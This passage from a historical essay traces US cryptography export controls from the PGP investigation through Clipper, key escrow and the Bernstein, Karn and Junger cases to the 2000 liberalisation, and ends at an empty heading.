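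The US attorney's office closed the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone. Zimmermann's lawyer published the prosecutor's letter in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). The letter concerned only the Usenet posting of June 1991. The lawyer also disclosed that the government had investigated a second person, whom he did not name.

Accounts differ on how long the investigation lasted. The closing letter came one day short of two years and eleven months after the first telephone call, so the "three years" that Zimmermann and his lawyer gave is about right. The investigation may have begun a little earlier, since the Customs investigator already had the PGP 2.0 manual when she called. Diffie and Landau write that the grand jury investigated for "over a year", but about two years and four months passed between the grand jury's first known orders and the end of the case. A circulated copy of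 the press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office is dated 11 January 1995, but the year must be a new-year slip, since Zimmermann dated his own message about the decision 11 January 1996.

The prosecutors never explained why they dropped the case. Dubois thought that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared losing in court. A judge could have ruled that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Diffie and Landau suggest that the publication of PGP's source code as a book influenced the decision. These explanations are guesses, but the first legal risk Dubois raised was real, because the government had no formal rule on when an internet posting became an export.

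Prosecutors would also have had trouble proving who exported the program and why. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he wrote that he had wanted the program to spread all over the world, but had not said so during the investigation because it would have helped the prosecution prove intent.

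The decision did not change the law. *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), a mailing-list message, quotes the prosecutor, William Keane, from the Wall Street Journal: "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export". Dubois gave his readers much the same warning.

Zimmermann believes the investigation made PGP more popular, and it did bring the program a lot of press attention. But it also frightened people who worked on PGP. When Zimmermann thanked the program's volunteers in print in 1994, he left out Hal Finney, who later set the Netscape challenge, because Finney lived where American prosecutors could charge him.

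### Source code printed as a book

In 1995 MIT Press published *PGP Source Code and Internals*, a book containing all of PGP's source code. The publisher used a typeface that optical character recognition software could easily read, so anyone with a scanner could turn the pages back into a working program.

The State Department had already allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, another book containing cryptographic source code. Zimmermann applied for the same ruling on the PGP book. He reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. If officials granted the ruling, the book could be exported while a disk containing the same text remained controlled.

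Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, reported from the University of Bremen that international distributors seemed to ignore the foreword's warning that the book of PGP source code might not be exportable. Hortmann, a mathematician, had asked some of his students to scan the book. They had already produced about 150 megabytes of images and were converting them to text. He expected to find most errors through partly automatic editing, and the rest when a compiler, the program that turns source code into object code, rejected the faulty lines.

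PGP had been available in Germany for years by then, but the students were trying to produce a copy that nobody had exported illegally. Hortmann planned to keep the images and every intermediate file to prove that the code came from the book and not from an illegal download. He was still checking whether German law allowed him to publish the result.

Diffie and Landau write that the American government did not challenge the claim that the Constitution's free speech protection covered a book of source code, although courts were beginning to consider whether source code was speech. When the Commerce Department took over regulation of most encryption exports in December 1996, its rules exempted printed source code but still controlled the same code on a disk. The department reserved the right to control printed code that people could scan.

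Zimmermann's new company, PGP Inc., used this exemption in 1997. It published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling about 6,000 pages, which activists bought and took to Norway, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Ståle Schumacher, who ran PGP's international website, told the paper that Zimmermann and the company had no part in the scanning. But the company had plainly designed the books for scanners. It printed checksums in them, which are short codes calculated from the text that volunteers could recalculate to find scanning errors.

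The volunteers found the work slow. The website Financial Cryptography (2008) reproduces the project's own figures of more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours. A volunteer who used the name Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, put the number of proofreaders at about 80 and described the problems. The scanning software turned "cfb", the abbreviation for a way of using a cipher, into "cib" or "cEb". Nobody could tell on paper how many spaces followed a tab. Programmers' explanatory comments took up perhaps 30% of the proofreading, though the program did not need them to run. The scanner sometimes misread the checksums too, and some of the printed pages were missing for part of the time.

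The next version, PGP 5.5, went much faster. Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, of Tilburg University in the Netherlands, scanned and corrected it in roughly 100 hours between Christmas 1997 and 5 January 1998. Nijssen explained in a reply published in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) that they now had an automatic page feeder, which handled about 10,000 pages without a misfeed. The publishers had also marked tabs and extra spaces in the books with small visible symbols. A repair program corrected typical scanning errors, so the two men could finish 100 pages in between half an hour and four hours.

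Scanning and correcting the printed code delayed the export of PGP 5.0 by only weeks and that of PGP 5.5 by less than two weeks. The ban on electronic copies was still somewhat useful to the government, because a company had to print thousands of pages and rely on people abroad to rebuild the program, which few software makers would do for every new release.

### SSLeay and the use of published descriptions

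*Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996) argued that stopping PGP would have achieved little, because he had written it from openly published research and someone elsewhere could and would have done the same. By then he chaired a company that wanted looser export rules, but events in Australia supported his argument.

In April 1995 Eric Young, a programmer in Brisbane, was looking for what he called a "mindless programming project", and his friend Tim Hudson suggested SSL, Netscape's encryption system. Young had already written software for DES, but he recalled in *SSLeay* (1995) that he had known nothing about public-key cryptography or number theory. He named the new software SSLeay, after his initials.

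The project shows how much a competent outsider could find in public. Young wrote his version of IDEA from its specification and took another method, MD5, from an internet standards document. RSA Data Security had published documents explaining how to store RSA keys. The company kept the design of RC4 secret, but someone had recently posted what was supposedly the cipher on an internet discussion group. Young also had to write the routines RSA needs for multiplying and dividing very large numbers. His routines had no fixed size limit, so they could handle 4,000-bit public keys as well as the 512-bit keys that American export rules allowed.

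People could download the library two or three months after he started work on it. In August he told a mailing list, in *Re: SSLeay - Whats the story* (1995), that companies could also use it free of charge. Foreign programmers could now build the full-strength version of Netscape's system into their own products in the same month that Doligez broke the export version.

Hudson added SSLeay to several existing programs. By September 1998, volunteers kept up-to-date copies of it in more than ten countries, including Finland, Poland, South Africa and Japan (Hudson and Young, 1998, *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ*). Other programmers combined it with Apache, a free program for running websites. In December 1998, a successor project released the first version of OpenSSL (OpenSSL, 2018).

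Zimmermann recalls that in a private conversation in 2004, Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, told him the agency had been particularly worried about PGP's source code because it would teach many people how to write strong public-key software. The worry was reasonable, but Young's experience suggests that withholding one program's source code would not have stopped the skill from spreading. He wrote the library himself to learn, using documents that the controls did not cover.

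### American programs finished abroad

The National Research Council pointed out that an American company could also sell a program's source code without encryption to a friendly foreign company, which would add the encryption and sell the finished product from its own country. A foreign company could also buy an American one that already owned encryption products, and the government generally did not try to recover those products.

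Netscape did something similar in public when it released its browser's source code under the name Mozilla on 31 March 1998, after removing all the encryption to comply with the export rules. Tech Monitor reported at the time that an Australian group, the Mozilla Crypto Group, had formed to put strong encryption back. By September the group had done so using SSLeay, and it called the result Cryptozilla. American officials could require Netscape to remove the encryption, but foreign programmers could see from the remaining code where to put a replacement. The rule against sockets was meant to prevent this, but open source code made that much harder.

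Another Australian program, Fortify, strengthened the encryption in finished browsers that Netscape had exported. According to McCullagh (1998) in *Fortification*, Netscape had won permission in June 1997 to export a browser that used strong encryption only for connections to banks. The browser therefore had to contain the strong cipher, along with a restriction on when to use it. Fortify, which was free, bypassed that restriction the following February. McKay (1998), in *Fortify for Netscape on OS/2*, offered users of the export browsers "full strength, 128-bit encryption" anywhere in the world and without conditions. The 1992 export terms had required that no other program could alter the encryption in an approved product, but a US test before export could not guarantee that a programmer in Sydney would not later find a way to do so.

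RSA Data Security, which had benefited from the 1992 agreement, also sought to develop encryption software abroad. In February 1996 the press reported that it had partnered with the Chinese government to fund new encryption software by Chinese scientists. It later opened an Australian office to bypass the American restrictions and hired Young and Hudson to work there, according to a *Wired* report carried by Linux Today.

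### Counting products and checking their quality

Critics of the controls often relied on a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a computer security company. Its researchers searched for products with encryption and collected brochures describing them. When the company presented its results to the National Research Council, during 1994 and 1995, it had identified 450 foreign products. By 30 March 1996 it had found 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones.

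The survey was good evidence that many foreign companies offered encryption, but weaker evidence that customers could rely on it. By the time the council examined its material, the company that ran the survey had brochures for the more than 800 products it had found, but working copies, such as a disk or a circuit board, of fewer than 10% of them. The council noted that a brochure does not prove that a product is on sale. The total also included products that encrypt badly along with those that encrypt well, and counted them equally.

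The council therefore read some of the brochures and manuals for foreign products. It found that many of the products were insecure even if their ciphers were sound, mostly because they handled keys badly. One British product accepted keys of a single character, though its manual recommended at least six. It used only letters and digits and ignored case, so there were 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible six-character keys. A computer that tried 830,000 keys a second, as the MIT student's did, could try them all in 44 minutes.

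Other manuals gave dangerous advice. One suggested that a user named Bill might choose the key "billbum". Another recommended a single master key for a whole organisation, which would let anyone who obtained it read everything. An Israeli product let users set the minimum key length to zero and came with a "super-password" from the manufacturer. Since the council had seen only what sellers chose to print, it thought proper testing would probably reveal more faults.

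These findings weaken the argument that foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere, but they do not show that American products were better. Trusted Information Systems had judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones, and the council had no reason to think American stand-alone encryption products were more secure on average. The council cited a magazine test of eight popular American programs with built-in encryption. The reviewer, who knew programming but not cryptography, opened the protected files of four of them in less than two hours. Few customers could tell a good product from a bad one, American or foreign.

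### Availability and use

Critics of the export controls often pointed to the encryption products that people could get abroad, while supporters noted that much of the foreign traffic American agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. The council thought both were partly right, because a strong program can be available without being widely used. An intelligence agency loses access only when the people it wants to overhear use the program.

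The council guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software in 1996. But most of it came as separate programs, so someone who wanted to send a message with PGP had to install it, create keys and find a correspondent who had done the same. Zimmermann told the Senate that PGP was the worldwide standard for encrypting email, which was true because hardly anyone encrypted email by other means. In 2000, nine years after PGP's release, Diffie and Landau called the share of the world's communications that cryptography protected "minuscule".

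Users also had to decide whether to trust a free program from strangers. The council warned that opponents of strong encryption could flood the internet with anonymous products that had hidden weaknesses. Camphausen asked whether the two people who scanned PGP 5.5 had finished so quickly because they had "special" support, and Nijssen replied that they had received none and would have refused it. Careful users could settle such doubts by studying the source code.

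Encryption became easy to use when manufacturers built it into browsers, word processors and operating systems, and the American government still had considerable power over such products. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose software with encryption from a foreign manufacturer. Companies such as Microsoft and Netscape, which had offices and foreign customers, risked far more by ignoring the export rules than an anonymous volunteer did.

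The low use of encryption does not prove that the controls worked. Americans seldom used it either, although they could legally buy encryption of any strength. The council thought that the export controls and a lack of concern about security were probably both responsible. The American market is an imperfect comparison, because the controls had also led companies to weaken the products they sold at home.

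The controls were also least effective against some of the NSA's most important targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the council observed that hostile states were the least likely to respect a software licence. The controls mainly kept encryption from people who would have used it if it had come with their software but would not go looking for it.

SSLeay began to narrow the gap between the encryption that was available and the encryption people used, because programmers could build it into other software and a website's customers did not have to install it themselves. But the browser and the website could use a cipher only if both supported it. If a shop in Hamburg ran Apache with 128-bit encryption, a customer with Netscape's ordinary export browser would still connect with a 40-bit key.

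## Court cases, key escrow and the lifting of most controls, 1993 to 2000

While PGP and SSLeay spread abroad, the American government tried to reach a deal with its software industry. Between 1993 and 1996 it made three offers to let companies export stronger encryption if the government could still obtain the keys. Officials called the arrangement key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key and hands it over when the government has legal authority to ask.

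### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with 80-bit keys. Diffie and Landau describe the plan as an attempt to replace DES with a stronger cipher that gave the government a permanent advantage. A wiretap on a pair of Clipper telephones would have worked like this:

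1. The telephones agree on a new 80-bit key and encrypt the conversation with it.
2. Each chip also transmits an access field. This holds the call's key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypts the whole field with another key, which all Clipper chips share.
3. Investigators with a court order open the field with the shared key and read the serial number.
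4. Two government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury, each hold one part of that chip's unique key. Neither part is any use alone. The investigators combine them, recover the call's key and decrypt the conversation.

The government adopted the design as a standard for federal agencies in February 1994 and promised manufacturers easy exports. Use outside government was voluntary, so criminals could buy something else. Few people wanted it. A foreign company had no reason to buy a telephone when two American agencies kept its keys. Cryptographers could not examine Skipjack because it was secret, and the scheme needed a special chip although software could already encrypt at almost no cost.

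The access field also had a flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a receiving chip checked only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could submit random fields until the chip accepted one. This took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then encrypt messages with Skipjack while sending a field that gave investigators no usable key. The search was too slow for setting up a telephone call but practical for email.

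### From 64-bit escrow to key recovery

In August 1995 the administration offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys if an approved agent held copies of the keys. The agent could now be a private firm, and the cipher did not have to be secret. A 64-bit key is about 17 million times as hard to find by brute force as a 40-bit one, so the offer appeared to be a large concession.

Critics asked why the government needed any limit on key length if it could get the key from the agent. Officials presumably wanted to be able to break the encryption if users disabled the escrow. The draft conditions also restricted how escrowed products could work with products without it, which would have made the escrowed products less useful. Foreign buyers had the same objection as before, and the software industry largely rejected the offer.

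The administration tried again in October 1996, now speaking of "key recovery" because, according to Diffie and Landau, "key escrow" had acquired a bad name. The terms appeared in the Federal Register (1996) that December. During 1997 and 1998, a company could export products with 56-bit DES, or a cipher of equal strength, if it filed a business plan with milestones for developing or selling products with key recovery. It had to renew its permission every six months, and renewal depended on its progress towards the milestones.

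Products that already had key recovery could use longer keys. Officials would look favourably on those for which an approved agent could supply what was needed to decrypt messages, and on those that let the government, with legal authority, read messages without the user's knowledge. After the two years, companies could keep supporting customers who had bought 56-bit products and sell them a proportionate number of extra copies.

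A few months earlier the National Research Council had recommended making products with DES easy to export, without requiring key recovery in return. The administration's plan in effect added that requirement. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, called the plan dangerous and warned that it would build government surveillance into communications worldwide (CDT 1996).

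Commercial demand for what the government wanted was also low. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee forgets a password or leaves, but it has hardly any use for a spare key to a telephone call or a web session, because it can start another. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, made this point in a joint critique. They also warned that a store of other people's keys would be expensive to run and an obvious target for thieves.

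In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government relaxed the rules for products with keys of up to 56 bits and no longer asked for key recovery in return. By then, as Diffie and Landau note, customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits. Customers saw no reason to accept less, because a stronger cipher seemed to cost no more to build or run than a weak one.

### The transfer to the Commerce Department

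Alongside the 1996 offer, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026 on 15 November. It moved encryption products, except those designed for military use, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. In a memorandum of the same day, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the market to the American economy. The Commerce Department's rules took effect on 30 December.

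Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign companies sold comparable products, which helped exporters, but the order removed this requirement for encryption. Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even if such products were available abroad, and that discussing those products in public or in court might reveal secrets.

Encryption software lost other exemptions too. According to *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (N.D. Cal. 1997), Commerce left most publicly available software and the results of basic research uncontrolled, but neither exemption covered encryption software. Americans also needed a licence to give foreigners training or technical help intended to aid the development of strong encryption abroad. The rules settled the question that had troubled Phil Zimmermann's prosecutors by treating the posting of encryption software on the internet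 as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep it from leaving the country.

Exporters needed a licence or a specific exception for every destination except Canada. Hecker wrote in January 2000 that the department would probably refuse many encryption applications as a matter of course. Officials moved from State to Commerce to do the work, and the Justice Department joined the reviews for the first time. In the memorandum accompanying the order, Clinton also directed that the products return to the Munitions List, where the law allowed, if the government could not maintain adequate controls under a new export law.

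### Karn's book and disk

Philip Karn, a network engineer, tested the rule that treated printed code and electronic code differently. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, and within three weeks the department said yes. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the source code printed in part five of the book. The department ruled that the disk was a munition, a position Karn summed up on his website as "Only Americans Can Type!" His appeals within the department failed, and he sued in September 1995.

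In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn on every point in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996). Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List. Karn argued that the bar covered only the list's general wording, but the judge decided that it also covered rulings on individual products.

The bar did not apply to constitutional claims, so Richey had to consider whether the rule violated Karn's right to free speech. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code. He then applied a test from the case of a man who had burned his draft card. Under that test, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally can stand if it serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. Richey thought the rule passed because the government wanted to stop foreign intelligence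 targets from encrypting their messages, whatever ideas the code might express.

Karn had also objected that the same ciphers were already available abroad. Richey refused to weigh this, because the President had judged that more cryptographic products would harm the country and a court should not second-guess foreign policy. He also did not find it irrational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

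The appeal court heard the case in January 1997, less than two weeks after the Commerce rules took effect, and sent it back to the lower court to consider the new rules (Karn, 2000). Richey died that March. His successor agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence, which gave Karn some hope of proving that the controls achieved nothing. But the government changed the rules again in January 2000, and the court dismissed the case as moot with Karn's consent. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) wrote that this was less satisfying than winning but gave him everything he wanted in practice.

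### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, noticed that the arms regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code of fixed length and are very hard to reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a method for turning such a function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

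In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish his work. The department told him he needed a licence for the code and for his academic paper about it, and later for a set of instructions in plain English. He sued in February 1995. That June the department conceded that the paper had never needed a licence.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. In December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on speech (Patel, 1996). But Clinton had ordered encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier, so Bernstein had to amend his case. In August 1997 Patel ruled against the Commerce rules as well. She forbade the government to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program,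 then suspended the order while the government appealed.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), a three-judge appeal panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. The government argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly. Fletcher, writing for the majority, answered that a computer could not use source code until another program had translated it, and that cryptographers wrote it for one another to read, much as mathematicians write equations. She added that speech keeps its protection even if it also does something useful.

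The majority objected above all to the power the rules gave officials. Commerce could refuse any export it considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and courts could not review its decision. The department had 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Officials also had frequent chances to misuse this power because encryption licensing regularly put scientific writing in front of them, whereas a city would seldom have the chance to punish a newspaper by denying it a building permit for a new printing plant.

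Fletcher called the holding narrow and expressed no opinion on object code, the form in which most companies sold their software. But in practice the ruling threatened more than the control of source code. The majority upheld Patel's wider declaration against the encryption rules because it could not remove the unlawful part of the rules without rewriting them line by line.

Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics could use source code to express ideas but thought most people wanted it as a tool. In his view, Bernstein could challenge how the government had applied the rules to him, but not the rules as a whole. Bright voted with Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's argument and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

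After the ruling, the government announced that Patel's order was still suspended and that people still needed a licence to post encryption software online, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration). On 30 September 1999 the appeal court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion. The January 2000 rules were issued before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel.

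Bernstein filed a new complaint in 2002, arguing that the remaining rules still burdened researchers. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer promised not to enforce parts of them, such as making researchers working together at a conference email officials each time they changed an algorithm. Patel then ended the case without ruling on whether the new rules were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates her decision to July 2003, but Bernstein (2003) announced it in October, in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*. According to Bernstein, she left him free to return if the government concretely threatened to enforce the rules against him.

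Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it included controlled software. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people overwhelmingly exported such code for its function.

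The appeal court reversed this in April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts still consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. Richey had declined to examine either point in Karn's case.

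Martin did not decide whether the rules met that standard. He sent the case back for the lower court to consider the January 2000 version. No court ever finally struck down the export controls on encryption. Bernstein won four rulings, but the government replaced the rules behind one of them before it could make a difference, and the order that might have stopped enforcement never took effect. The ruling in Junger's case remained a precedent that source code is expressive, but it did not invalidate any export rule.

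### A machine for finding DES keys

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Karn and Bernstein, revealed a machine it had built to break DES. It cost less than $250,000 and used about 1,800 custom chips, which together tried around 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would have taken a little over nine days. The machine found the key to a public challenge message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

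Diffie and Hellman had predicted such a machine in 1977 and put its cost at $20 million. Volunteers had broken a DES message in 1997, but it took them several months and thousands of ordinary computers. The new machine showed that a small organisation could break DES in days with its own equipment. The table shows how long a machine of the same speed would take to try every key at each length that had featured in American policy. The times are only a rough guide for ciphers other than DES, which would need different chips.

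| Key length | Role in policy | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export limit from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | Key-recovery offer of 1996, relaxed in 1998 | 9 days |
| 64 bits | Escrow offer of 1995 | 6½ years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip | About 426,000 years |

Two months after the demonstration, the government relaxed its export controls on 56-bit products. Companies could now sell abroad a cipher that a civil liberties group had broken with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

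### The 64-bit limit at Wassenaar

American companies had long complained that foreign competitors faced looser rules. The Clinton administration could respond by relaxing its own controls or by persuading other governments to tighten theirs. In December 1998 it appeared to have persuaded them, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had replaced CoCom, agreed not to control mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. Diffie and Landau call this a coup for the administration because it implied that members, including some that had never restricted encryption exports, would control anything stronger.

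A single machine like the foundation's could not have searched all 64-bit keys in a practical time, but 256 of them could have done so in about nine days. Based on what the foundation spent, 256 machines would have cost up to $64 million, which a large intelligence agency could afford. The limit would therefore have protected users from most criminals but not from a major government.

But Wassenaar let each country decide how to apply the list, and European governments were becoming suspicious of American motives. A study for the European Parliament in April 1999 described Echelon, a network through which the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that it existed to steal business secrets. The American government denied passing covert intelligence to its companies, though it said it used intelligence to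 help them against foreign bribery. Diffie and Landau argue that the affair led countries as different as Denmark, which had no controls, and France, which had strict ones, to agree on the need for strong encryption.

### Congress and the January 2000 rules

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996. The later versions, called SAFE (Security and Freedom through Encryption), would have limited the administration's power to restrict exports and guaranteed Americans the right to use any encryption. Clinton promised a veto, and none of the bills had enough support to override it. But support grew, and by 1999 more than half the House had signed on as sponsors. That year a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote.

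On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself. This let it keep the power to tighten the controls again, which a new law would have taken away. The rules came out on 14 January 2000, and key length was no longer a major factor in what companies could export.

Export rules now depended on who would use the product and how the company sold it. A product counted as "retail" if it sold widely and in large numbers, needed little support after sale and was not customised for each buyer. The company had to submit a retail product for a single technical review, and could ship it almost anywhere if it heard nothing within 30 days. The government could take longer if it decided the review was not going properly, a condition Diffie and Landau criticise as vague.

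Products meant to protect large communications networks could not count as retail. Companies could sell many of these products to private customers but needed a licence to sell them to foreign governments. This distinction caused trouble from the start because many national telephone companies were partly state-owned. It also shows which controls the intelligence agencies most wanted to keep, since national communications systems were their main targets.

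Anyone could now post open source encryption code online after notifying the government. Programmers who charged businesses for using their published source code could post it on the same terms, but needed approval before selling a licence to a foreign customer.

These rules soon looked strict by European standards. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption export controls among its members and for sales to close partners, including Japan, Switzerland and the United States. A German company could then sell to a French ministry without the licence that an American company needed. On 17 July the Clinton administration responded by dropping its licence requirement for the EU and most of the same partners. Companies still had to submit their products for review but could ship them without waiting for the result. That December the Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit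 limit on mass-market products.

### Why the government gave way

People involved in the lawsuits gave them some of the credit for the looser controls. McCullagh (2003), in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, reported that the administration had relaxed the rules and moved them to Commerce in response to the suits. The government disputed that the suits prompted the 1996 transfer. In its 2002 brief in Bernstein's case, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, it pointed out that Clinton announced the move three weeks before Patel ruled against the arms regulations, and admitted that licensing policy stayed largely the same. The dates support the government, but its lawyers already had reason to worry because Patel had ruled in April that code was speech.

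The lawsuits probably mattered more in 1999. The government had lost in the appeals court that May and risked a Supreme Court decision that could have ended its power to license source code. Letting people publish open source code after a simple notice removed most of what Karn and Bernstein had complained about and avoided a final ruling. But the court had suspended Patel's order, so the government did not have to change the rules that autumn. The government also freed finished commercial products, which the judges' reasoning had not covered.

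Pressure from industry and Congress explains that part better. The announcement came as the SAFE bill was heading for a vote. Vice President Al Gore was also running for president, and Diffie and Landau note that he needed the support of Silicon Valley, where the controls were very unpopular.

They also point to the internet, which created huge demand for encryption and made software harder to contain. Open source programs were harder still to control because they were written by loose groups of volunteers in several countries, with no head office that officials could threaten with refusal of a licence. These pressures had been building for years, so they explain why the controls became hard to defend but not why the government gave way in September 1999.

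The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies had little reason to put strong encryption in products they could not sell abroad. Diffie and Landau suggest that the intelligence agencies had lost enthusiasm as well. In public the administration had justified the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and its proposals came to suit police officers with a court order for one suspect's messages. That access did little to help an agency that wanted to sift foreign communications in bulk. Diffie and Landau's explanation is plausible, but it rests on their reading of events rather than on anything the agencies said.

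European fears of American spying are a weaker explanation for the January rules. The best-known American admission of such spying, a newspaper article by the former CIA director James Woolsey, appeared only in March 2000. The fears help explain why Europe went further that June, and the United States changed its own rules in July in direct response to Europe.

### What remains in 2026

The United States still controls exports of encryption, but the rules now mostly require paperwork. The Munitions List covers encryption designed for military use, and the Commerce Control List covers most other strong encryption. A revision in March 2021 ended the duty to notify the government before publishing open source encryption code, unless the code uses "non-standard" cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods.

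Companies can classify most ordinary products themselves and export them without a licence, though some must send the government a yearly list of what they have classified. More sensitive products, such as equipment for large networks and tools for breaking into them, still need a government review and a 30-day wait. Companies also need licences to sell some of these products to government customers outside a list of favoured countries. The general permission for encryption exports does not cover embargoed countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

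## What the cryptography controls delayed and the flaws they left

The National Research Council reported in 1996 that officials wanted the cryptography controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let them monitor and influence commercial products. By that standard, the controls could have worked even though PGP reached other countries in 1991, if they delayed the use of strong encryption by some years among the people American agencies wanted to overhear.

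### How much the controls delayed

The council concluded that the controls had delayed the use of encryption abroad, as their supporters claimed. The controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption. Very few foreign companies had filled the gap with ordinary programs that had encryption built in, so encryption was bound to spread more slowly outside the United States. The lost sales that software companies cited as their main argument against the controls were also evidence that the controls had an effect.

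The council did not estimate the length of the delay, but web browsers give a rough idea. By early 1996 Americans could buy a version of Netscape Navigator with 128-bit keys. Most foreigners could not get an equally strong American browser until the rules changed in January 2000, about four years later. People who had heard of Fortify, the free Australian program, could use it to strengthen their export browsers from February 1998.

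Critics were right that the controls could not affect the major powers, which had their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice. The council expected organisations with more money and more at stake to develop their own encryption more often, so large corporations and rich governments were more likely to do it than small companies and poor governments. The controls therefore mainly delayed those with fewer resources. Some of them were probably intelligence targets too, but outsiders cannot tell how many, or how much useful intelligence the delay preserved.

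The overall effect on the use of encryption is hard to measure without a comparison group that the controls left unaffected. Americans seldom used encryption either, but the controls had weakened many of their products too. Denmark did not restrict cryptography exports, but Danes who used American browsers still got the weak export versions.

Diffie and Landau give two further reasons why so little of the world's communication was encrypted in 2000. Engineers found it hard to build cryptography into communications systems securely. Buyers had to spend heavily at the start and got little benefit until nearly everyone they dealt with had encryption too. Both problems would have slowed the spread of encryption under any export policy. They also made the market fragile, so political opposition could do more damage than it would have to a product people were eager to buy.

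The controls probably did better on their second aim, at least with established companies, because licensing decisions affected how those companies designed their products. One large software company sold its main product in modules that customers assembled. The export rules covered any modular product that could accept encryption, and the company found no sensible way to sell one that qualified for easy export. As a result, its American customers got much weaker encryption than they otherwise would have. Officials had no such influence over volunteers abroad like Eric Young, the author of SSLeay. The government kept product review longer than any other part of the system, and still required it of companies after January 2000.

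### Forty years out of fifty

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge them generously. They write that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread deployment of cryptography, and that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years". In the 1990s, changes in computing and communications increased the private sector's need for security and made the policy a Cold War relic.

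Much of that success came easily because civilians in the 1950s had hardly any use for encryption. Diffie and Landau themselves point out that an export ban cost American companies little in 1950, when they had few foreign customers to lose. Foreign governments wanted cipher machines, but many bought them from Crypto AG, whose sales American export licences did not cover.

Substantial civilian demand for encryption appeared only when banks began connecting their computers in the late 1960s, and later rules let banks have strong encryption. The controls could therefore have delayed much civilian use in perhaps fifteen or twenty of the forty years, and demand was still small for most of that time.

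The clearest evidence of delay comes from the 1990s, the decade in which Diffie and Landau say the policy failed. Millions of people then used browsers and operating systems whose makers had chosen 40-bit keys because of the export rules. Diffie and Landau seem to judge the policy by whether the government could sustain it, and by 2000 it could not. If the aim was delay, the policy was still achieving something in its last decade, but it did much more harm to American companies and their customers than before.

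### The 1996 committee's judgement

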